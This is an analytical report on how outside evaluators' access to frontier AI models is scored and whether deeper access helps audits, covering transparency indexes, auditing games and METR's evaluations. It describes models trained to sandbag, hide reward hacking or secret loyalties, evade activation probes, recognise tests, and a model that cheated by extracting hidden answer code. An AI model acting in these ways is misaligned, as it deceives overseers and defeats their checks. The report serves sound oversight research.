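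The 2025 edition changed the indicators as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added questions on subjects such as usage data and monitoring. According to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), the team also raised the standard for several indicators. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index. The team compiled the information for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports in 2024. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

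Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, but both the indicators and the source of information had changed for these companies. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, although they wrote their own reports in both years, so a change in who wrote the report can't explain these declines. The new indicators and different flagship models might explain part of them.

Wan and colleagues interpret the lower average as a decline in transparency. Their best evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. (A 2026 citation of this index refers to the same edition, which Wan and colleagues published in a journal that year.)

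A scorer can separate a change in developers from a change in the rules by scoring the new facts under both sets of rules. If S(facts, rules) is a developer's score, then

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(new, old)] + [S(new, old) − S(old, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the rules, and the second is the change in the developer. Suppose a developer scored 50 in the old edition and 42 in the new one, but would have scored 53 in the new one under the old rules. Its published score fell by 8 even though it improved by 3 on the original measure. An access scale that changes its definitions should score at least one year under both the old and new definitions. It should likewise score a year both ways when it switches from researchers to developers as its source of information, or the reverse.

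### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute collects evidence on AI companies, and an independent panel of experts grades the companies. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and groups 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

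The summary of results has no separate grade for external testing. Risk assessment and information sharing are the closest domains.

| Company | Overall | Points | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ |
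| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade for risk assessment, but Anthropic is ahead on information sharing. Meta got the same grade for both, and every other company did better on information sharing. Most of the companies would therefore look better if information sharing, rather than risk assessment, were used as a proxy for access. Neither grade shows whether evaluators had a helpful-only model, how long they had it or what they could publish.

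The letters can exaggerate small differences. The index uses the American grade-point scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, so a company apparently has to reach the full value to get the higher letter. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with 2.28, which is 0.02 points short of a C+. The table of grades gives only one result for each company in each domain. It doesn't show how much the panel members differed, and without that a reader can't tell whether a gap this small means anything.

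Ranks have a similar problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both had a D in the previous edition.

The index's sources of information have changed too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the Winter 2025 edition. A later change in one of these companies' grades could partly depend on whether the company answered again and how much it revealed.

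An expert on a panel could still decide that three days with a powerful model were too short for a serious test, even if the developer had granted every item on a checklist. If organisers use a panel to grade access, its members should grade independently before any discussion, and the organisers should then publish each member's grades, anonymously if necessary, with reasons. With more than two graders, a related statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha can replace Cohen's kappa.

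### Disclosure is not access

Anyone can check a score based on public documents, but a developer that grants deep access under confidential contracts could score lower than one that publishes a detailed policy offering very little access.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with an example. A developer that disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour would get the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour but kept it private would not. They caution that the index measures transparency, not responsible conduct, and argue that disclosure is a first step because it gives others the information they need to judge a company's practices. They used only public information to make the results reproducible and support public accountability, even though governments and customers might know more.

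This is a good defence of a transparency index, but also a reason not to use one to measure access. Of the three access indicators, the one on protocols gives credit for describing a protocol, while the other two measure whether outsiders can actually query the model or get its weights. The index's rules also generally give a point to a developer that openly admits not doing something. That makes sense when the aim is to reward candour, but an access scale with the same rule would give developers credit for admitting that they refuse access.

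A simple improvement would be to score each item as "granted", "refused" or "not disclosed". Suppose developer A grants 15 of 20 items but discloses only six of them, while developer B grants eight and discloses its position on all 20. A count of publicly confirmed items would put B ahead, 8 to 6. With three categories, A's score would be between 6 and 20, and B's would be exactly 8. The public evidence doesn't show which developer grants more access, and the width of A's range shows how much A has left undisclosed.

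Confidential evidence could narrow that range. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues note that companies can disclose information privately to governments or customers, and they suggest that an index could give credit for this. Signatories of the Code of Practice have to send descriptions of access to the EU's AI Office. Two staff members there could score these descriptions independently, and the office could publish the scores and how closely they agreed while keeping the contracts private. Readers would have to trust the office's reading of the documents, so it should report these scores separately from those that anyone can check.

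## Experiments that test whether deeper access changes what evaluators find

To test the criterion validity of an access scale, researchers check whether evaluators who score higher on it find more faults. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults there are to find, so researchers use auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is.

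### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted) and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with differing access then examined the model, and three found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that read the model's activations could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

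Four teams are too few to isolate the effect of access. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the team with the least access one time in four. Teams also differ in skill and method, and all four examined the same model with the same fault. With eight teams, half with deep access and half with shallow, four failures would all fall on the shallow-access teams by chance only one time in 70.

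The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with automated agents. One of these agents, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared methods that need different kinds of access. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged by underperforming unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The team could use the password to prove that these two models were capable of more. The other three were benign, although two of them had odd behaviors meant to cause false alarms.

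A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. To win, the team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging the team gave each model.

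| Model | What its makers had done | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | made it underperform on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | made it underperform only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

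The evaluators classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the rules for winning, so the verdicts are more informative than the exact probabilities.

Black-box methods did worst. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability helped some benign models more than Cedar. After the first phase, the evaluators wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In an easier practice game, black-box methods had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

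The evaluators also used probes, which are simple classifiers that score a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests. But the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also raised the scores for those models, and Maple scored high because the evaluators had calibrated the probes on too narrow a set of conversations. The evaluators noticed some of these faults but had no clean way to correct for them, so they relied mainly on prompting. They would have done somewhat better if they had trusted the probes.

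Training worked best. The evaluators trained a model on one correct answer to a test and measured how much its score rose. Cedar improved so much that they reversed their verdict on it. They ran out of time to do this for tests that involved tools, including the only test on which Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points on that test. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the evaluators suspicious of it. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it occurred, though an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need proof.

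The first phase allowed evaluators to study activations, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3, but not to fine-tune, which they place at AL2. Fine-tuning, the lower-level method, turned out to be more useful. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators had already spent 160 hours on the same models before training them. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate detection rates from one team and ten models over the two games. They also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for reasons of their own.

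### Tests that modify the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether tests that change a model's weights or activations reveal failures that prompts miss. They used eight methods to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, forget hazardous biology. This gave them 65 models, including versions from different points in the process. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six that modified the model, and measured the results with multiple-choice questions.

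The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After one of the most successful forgetting methods, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best method of modifying the model raised it to 66%.

Across the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt-based attack in 64 cases. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat these in 60 cases. They also tried to predict how badly each model would do under the worst prompt-based attack. With four predictors, adding results from modified models raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest but useful gain that increased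 the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

For an open model, or one that customers can fine-tune, these fine-tuning tests measure a real threat directly. For a closed model that users can only prompt, they give a cautious estimate, since fine-tuning may bring out knowledge that no prompt could reach. An evaluator who reports such a result should say whether it is a direct measurement or a cautious estimate.

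The comparison also isn't strictly between black-box and white-box access, because two of the five prompt-based attacks used gradients to find their prompts and another used the model's own probabilities. An evaluator with an ordinary account could not have run these three attacks, so the study probably understates what fine-tuning adds for that evaluator. All the models came from one small base model, and other models may behave differently.

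### Automated evaluators with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a tool. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The agent had the same text budget whichever tools it was given, and it ran 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

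The table shows the share of runs in which one of the ten guesses was right. For some rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with helper | black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side, with helper | black-box | 53.2% |
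| Writing the start of the model's answer, with helper | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | white-box | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, which used the model's internals, helped most on the easiest targets. These targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. The tools raised average success on them from 40.2% to 46.9%. When targets had stronger training against confession, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. On the hardest targets, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

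More access can reduce what evaluators find in a fixed time, even though someone with white-box access can do everything that black-box access allows. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

Better software made more difference than deeper access. The helper model raised success with text completion by about 23 points without changing the agent's access. Any test of an access scale therefore has to give evaluators equally good tools at every level, so that differences in tools aren't mistaken for effects of access.

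Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where small automated auditors had to guess what a model knew but refused to say. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. White-box tools consistently helped the auditors, but black-box techniques that supplied the start of a reply worked best in every setting.

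Cywiński and colleagues point out that some of these black-box techniques require more than a standard API offers. A developer may not let customers begin the model's answer, write part of the user's turn or drop the chat format. An access scale should list these options separately, because some evaluators with black-box access may lack the tools that did best in both studies.

AuditBench has its own limits as evidence. Its agent received one added tool at a time, while a human team with deep access could combine several. The scoring also didn't penalize wrong guesses as long as one of the agent's ten guesses was right, so the scores are a poor measure of false alarms.

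### What evaluators know about the model

Access to information can matter as much as access to the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three small Qwen models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances by encouraging users with extreme views to act on those views. They then tested the models with five black-box techniques and varied how much the auditor knew.

The techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew what triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead of the trigger, detection reached 17% at best. Each result is based on 30 answers, so a technique that found nothing could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. A separate automated auditor, which held longer conversations, also failed to distinguish the trained models from ordinary ones until it was given the politician's name.

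Access to the training data was more useful. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random examples from each dataset and had another model rate how concerning each one was. The model picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though less precisely than in datasets with more of them. At that rate, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one planted example. If one example in 10,000 were harmful, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Reading training data is a good method in principle, but its value depends on how much of the data the developer lets the auditor search.

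### From planted faults to ordinary behaviour

Most of these studies planted faults in open models through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, which may make the fault easier to find than one that arises naturally. White-box tools could therefore perform better in auditing games than in practice.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this concern. The researchers studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading variable names. For each case, an automated evaluator predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour, and the researchers checked by making the change and rerunning the model. Some evaluators saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools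 that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, although the researchers had chosen each one because it had helped in earlier auditing games.

The accompanying paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), suggests a reason. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the evaluator could already see in the transcript. In cases where the change did have an effect, only 0.6% of one tool's outputs described the feature as causing the behaviour.

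Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use these tools on more complex behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, and often when no one can check the answer by experiment. Complex behaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations. Their result is still a reason not to assume that success with planted faults will carry over to other cases.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. An Anthropic researcher then had two hours to judge the five models, and he identified all of them correctly. The agent's own scores and summaries revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples in individual transcripts were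 hard to spot among thousands of others.

Neither the agent's tests nor the researcher's review relied on activations, so evaluators can find some serious faults in a leading model without deep access. But these saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. The auditor also played a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider with the same transcripts might have done worse.

### Models that recognise tests

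Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes the main recent argument for deeper access. Apollo wrote it with AVERI, and it runs as follows:

1. Some models can tell that they are in a test, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result.
2. Good behaviour in a black-box test is then weak evidence of good behaviour in use.
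3. The chain of thought reveals the problem only when the model writes down its suspicion.
4. Evaluators therefore need to read activations, and to use a version of the model in which the developer has suppressed the recognition of tests.

In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3 to test whether thinking about being in a test affects its behaviour. When the researchers removed such reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the reasoning affects behaviour, because both removing and inserting it changed the rate. Editing a model's reasoning requires more access than an ordinary account provides, but it does not require access to activations.

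For the third step, Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. Tools that read the model's internals found unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Without knowing when the model was actually aware of a test, no one can say how many of the 6.5% were false alarms. Double negatives were enough to make Taylor and colleagues' probes give wrong results, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive.

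Apollo also argues that it is harder for training to hide warning signs in a model's activations than in its outputs. That may be true today, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade detectors that read activations. In their own study, they barred the people who made the models from trying to train this evasion.

Suppressing a model's ability to recognise tests is more promising, because evaluators can see how its behaviour changes as a result. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The false confessions in AuditBench show why such results need a control. An evaluator could make an unrelated change of the same size to the activations and check that it doesn't cause the same misbehaviour.

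The success of black-box methods in AuditBench does not refute Apollo's argument, since none of the 14 planted behaviours depended on whether the model identified the situation as a test. The sandbagging game tests the argument more closely and supports Apollo's view that outputs can mislead, but fine-tuning did more than access to activations to overcome this. Apollo also asks for fine-tuning access, the raw chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards, and the case for these is stronger than the case for giving evaluators activations by default.

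One of Apollo's requests is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer used in its own tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This request doesn't depend on which method works best, and it would let evaluators check the developer's claims. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such a rule, but that is no reason to reject it.

### The match between method and question

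In these experiments, the best method depended on the question. Fine-tuning was best for measuring how much a model could do, unusual prompt formats were best for bringing out hidden habits, and inspecting the training data exposed a loyalty that conversation missed. If gains had risen steadily with the level of access, activations would have beaten fine-tuning, and both would have beaten black-box methods. A cumulative scale can still describe what evaluators are able to try, but it predicts poorly what they will find unless it takes the question into account.

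This is a reason to report access as a profile rather than a single level. Researchers should also test criterion validity separately for each kind of question, because a scale might predict well who finds suppressed abilities but poorly who finds secret loyalties, and an average would hide the difference.

### A randomised study of access

A better test would use the same evaluators, the same models and the same amount of time, and assign access at random. To measure the effects of access to fine-tuning, activations and training data, researchers could grant or withhold each one independently, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Every audit would then provide evidence about all three. With a larger sample, the design would also show whether they work better together, for instance whether activations help more once evaluators have seen the training data.

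Such a study needs many audits. If the detection rate is 40% without an item and 60% with it, the number of audits required in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94.

That makes 188 audits. At 160 person-hours each, as in the first phase of the sandbagging game, they would take about 30,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of one person's work. More audits could be needed because those by the same team are not fully independent. Researchers could reduce the number by having each team examine several models under different packages and comparing that team's results across packages, though no team could examine the same fault twice.

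Automated agents make a large study affordable. Researchers could use them to test all eight packages, then repeat the most informative comparisons with people. If access affects agents and people differently, the agents' results would be a poor guide to human audits.

Several details would affect what the study could prove:

- Everyone should train on all the tools before learning which package they have. Otherwise the study would confuse access with experience.
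- Researchers should compare evaluators by the access they received, whether or not they used it. In AuditBench, the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and that is part of the practical value of access.
- Some models should be benign, with odd habits like Baobab's, and false alarms should count against the evaluators. A team that calls every model dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score.
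- Some faults should disappear when a model recognises a test, since this is the case Apollo is worried about.
- The time limit should vary between two or more values, because deeper methods may take longer to pay off. The team that missed Oak had the right method and too few hours.

To learn about frontier models, researchers would need a developer to host the study on its own systems. An outside group should choose the faults, since a developer could easily pick ones that its preferred tools are good at finding. Natural faults have no known answers to check against, but evaluators could write down specific predictions about how a model will behave. People who don't know which access each evaluator had could then run experiments to check those predictions.

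## Tests before release and METR's assessment of four companies

Researchers running an experiment can decide what each evaluator may use, but in a contracted test the developer decides. The public learns the terms of access only from the evaluator's report or from the system card, a document the developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. METR has published more than a dozen evaluator reports since 2023, so its work best shows how the terms have varied.

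### Early tests

METR did its first pre-release tests in early 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version OpenAI later released, and METR could not fine-tune any of them. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

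METR later said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release. A score for model access alone would reflect the missing version and the lack of fine-tuning, but not the lack of a right to publish.

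In 2024 a critic of the leading companies argued that they barely used outside evaluators. The only recent case of pre-release access he had found was Google DeepMind's sharing of a model with the UK AI Safety Institute, which he called minimal. He then corrected himself, because Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro described another set of outside tests. Several groups had black-box access to a version of that model for some weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week. Simple counts of published arrangements are probably too low, since even someone following the subject closely missed these tests.

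One proposal in the same debate was that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This rule would be easy to check and would cover models that a company uses only internally, but it would not give METR any particular depth of access or the right to publish.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR could study the model's reasoning as well as its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of this reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also completed an "assurance checklist", and its responses made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

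The checklist helps evaluators interpret the chain of thought. Reading a model's reasoning reveals much less if the developer has trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless, and an evaluator can't easily detect such training from the text. The chain of thought is therefore more useful when the developer also states whether it trained the model this way, and a scorer should record the chain of thought and the developer's statement together.

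An attestation is also more useful if the evaluator can ask follow-up questions. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, it asked for similar assurances, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees. The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Anthropic might have missed them if it had only filled in a form.

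For GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported on in June 2026, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through an API;
- the raw chain of thought, also through an API;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for outside assessors;
- updated answers to key questions from METR's risk assessment of four companies earlier that year.

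This was a clear improvement on the GPT-4 test, since METR now had the final version. The post does not define "railfree". The name suggests that OpenAI had removed some safeguards, but it is unclear whether that meant the model's training to refuse, the separate filters or both. METR also does not say how many days the test lasted, so readers cannot tell whether it was long enough for even the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels.

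METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
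|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have produced an estimate near the top of this range. Access to the chain of thought, which had exposed cheating by GPT-5, can therefore greatly change a capability score.

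METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An independent evaluator can reasonably rely in part on the developer's own results if it discloses this, as METR did, but the conclusion then provides less assurance.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour inside the company and reported it. It argued that a company able to catch fairly overt cheating and concealment would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. But it acknowledged that a later model with fewer visible faults might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional pre-release test can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

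### Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, through an API over ten business days. That is half the 20 days the European Code of Practice gives as an example, but more than the week or less outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agreement was unpaid and covered AI research and development. METR used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of conceptual reasoning.

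METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing the model mainly helps answer the first question, so ten days of API access could be adequate for that one but nearly useless for the second. To answer the second, an evaluator would need evidence about the company's recent past, such as internal measurements or interviews with staff.

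In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the system card's summary could easily think that an outsider had confirmed Anthropic's decision.

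Anthropic's staff also tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 on a simulated covert influence campaign. Apollo recommends that outside evaluators have access equivalent to the developer's own. To check this, a scorer would need lists of the versions used inside the company and the versions each evaluator received. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design as another outside evaluator, but a scorer can't grade access from a name alone.

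### Reviews of documents

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of an Anthropic model between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But METR reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports during those 17 months. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the February and March 2026 versions separately, and said it would publish an updated review if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

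A measure based only on pre-release model tests would show a long gap at Anthropic, although METR was reading confidential documents for part of that time. A measure can also overstate access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but had no separate evidence to check its facts.

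The depth of access can also vary between projects with the same developer. Apollo could edit o3's reasoning in its experiment with OpenAI, while METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol includes reading the raw chain of thought but not editing it. Scorers should grade each project separately, because saying that OpenAI "works with" both organisations would hide this difference.

### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's list marks 12 evaluations as partnerships, all of them on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without any company involvement. METR could test these models without permission because their weights were public.

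METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments and says xAI has provided access and tokens. This information doesn't show which versions METR could use before a release, for how long or with which safeguards. A scorer should leave those items blank until someone has checked each company's system cards. The scorer should also distinguish "not yet checked" from a confirmed refusal to disclose. Otherwise, the companies that work most closely with METR would seem more open simply because METR's reports are easy to find.

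### Control over the published text

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. The terms of its reports differ most on who controls the text.

| Date of publication | Work | Developer's rights |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | each company approved the use of its non-public information, but none could veto the report |
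| June 2026 | test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post |
| September 2026 | test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off the final text |
| October 2026 | review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication |

A company can have a much broader right to approve a text than it uses in practice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review was only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Jurkovic and colleagues also report no redactions and only minor changes.

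The contract terms and the outcome both matter and need separate entries, because these arrangements would score low for publication on the first and high on the second. A company's record of never using its veto is reassuring, but it does not show what the company would do with a finding that could seriously damage it. Evaluators may also soften a draft before the company sees it, which a record of redactions would not show.

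The table also shows that the terms did not improve steadily. In May 2026, METR published a report on OpenAI and three other companies, none of which could block it. A month later, OpenAI again had the right to approve METR's text on a single model. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced new ones for independent evaluators. The new terms included employee-level access for some of METR's staff. Scores should therefore include the dates of both the agreement and publication. Otherwise, the October review would look like evidence that Anthropic's new terms included a veto.

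### One protocol for four companies

Tests of single models differ so much that it is hard to compare developers. The best attempt so far to put several developers through the same process is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report, published in May 2026, concerns "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

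METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and it didn't tie the work to a product launch. Each company provided:

- access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought;
- non-public information about what those models could do;
- non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally;
- information about trends in the pace of its progress.

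Some of this does not clearly fit any of Charnock and colleagues' four subjects of model information. An AI agent used inside a company can cause harm long before the company decides to sell it, so an evaluator also needs to know which tasks employees give it and who monitors it.

METR asked what harmful actions agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. For the first question, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about their own use of agents. For the second, it gathered incidents from public documents, its own tests and confidential reports by the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a total of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

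The third question shows how information about a model can make access to it more useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which METR knew from information about the models' architecture. METR also tested the models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This evidence made it more likely that someone monitoring the chain of thought would see a complicated plan, which access to the text alone would not have shown.

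METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It said its broad analysis and deep access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR is judging its own work here, but the claim is plausible because tests of a single model cannot show how a company monitors thousands of its agents.

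### From private reports to a public one

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which pieces of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft to notify them, without asking for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

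METR's public report states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted information that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this and have to take METR's word for it, but without the statement they would have no idea whether the missing material mattered.

But the statement gives little indication of how much was missing. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed without any note in the text. To help measure access, METR could also publish the number of redactions and the general subject of each, such as model architecture or security, without revealing the contents.

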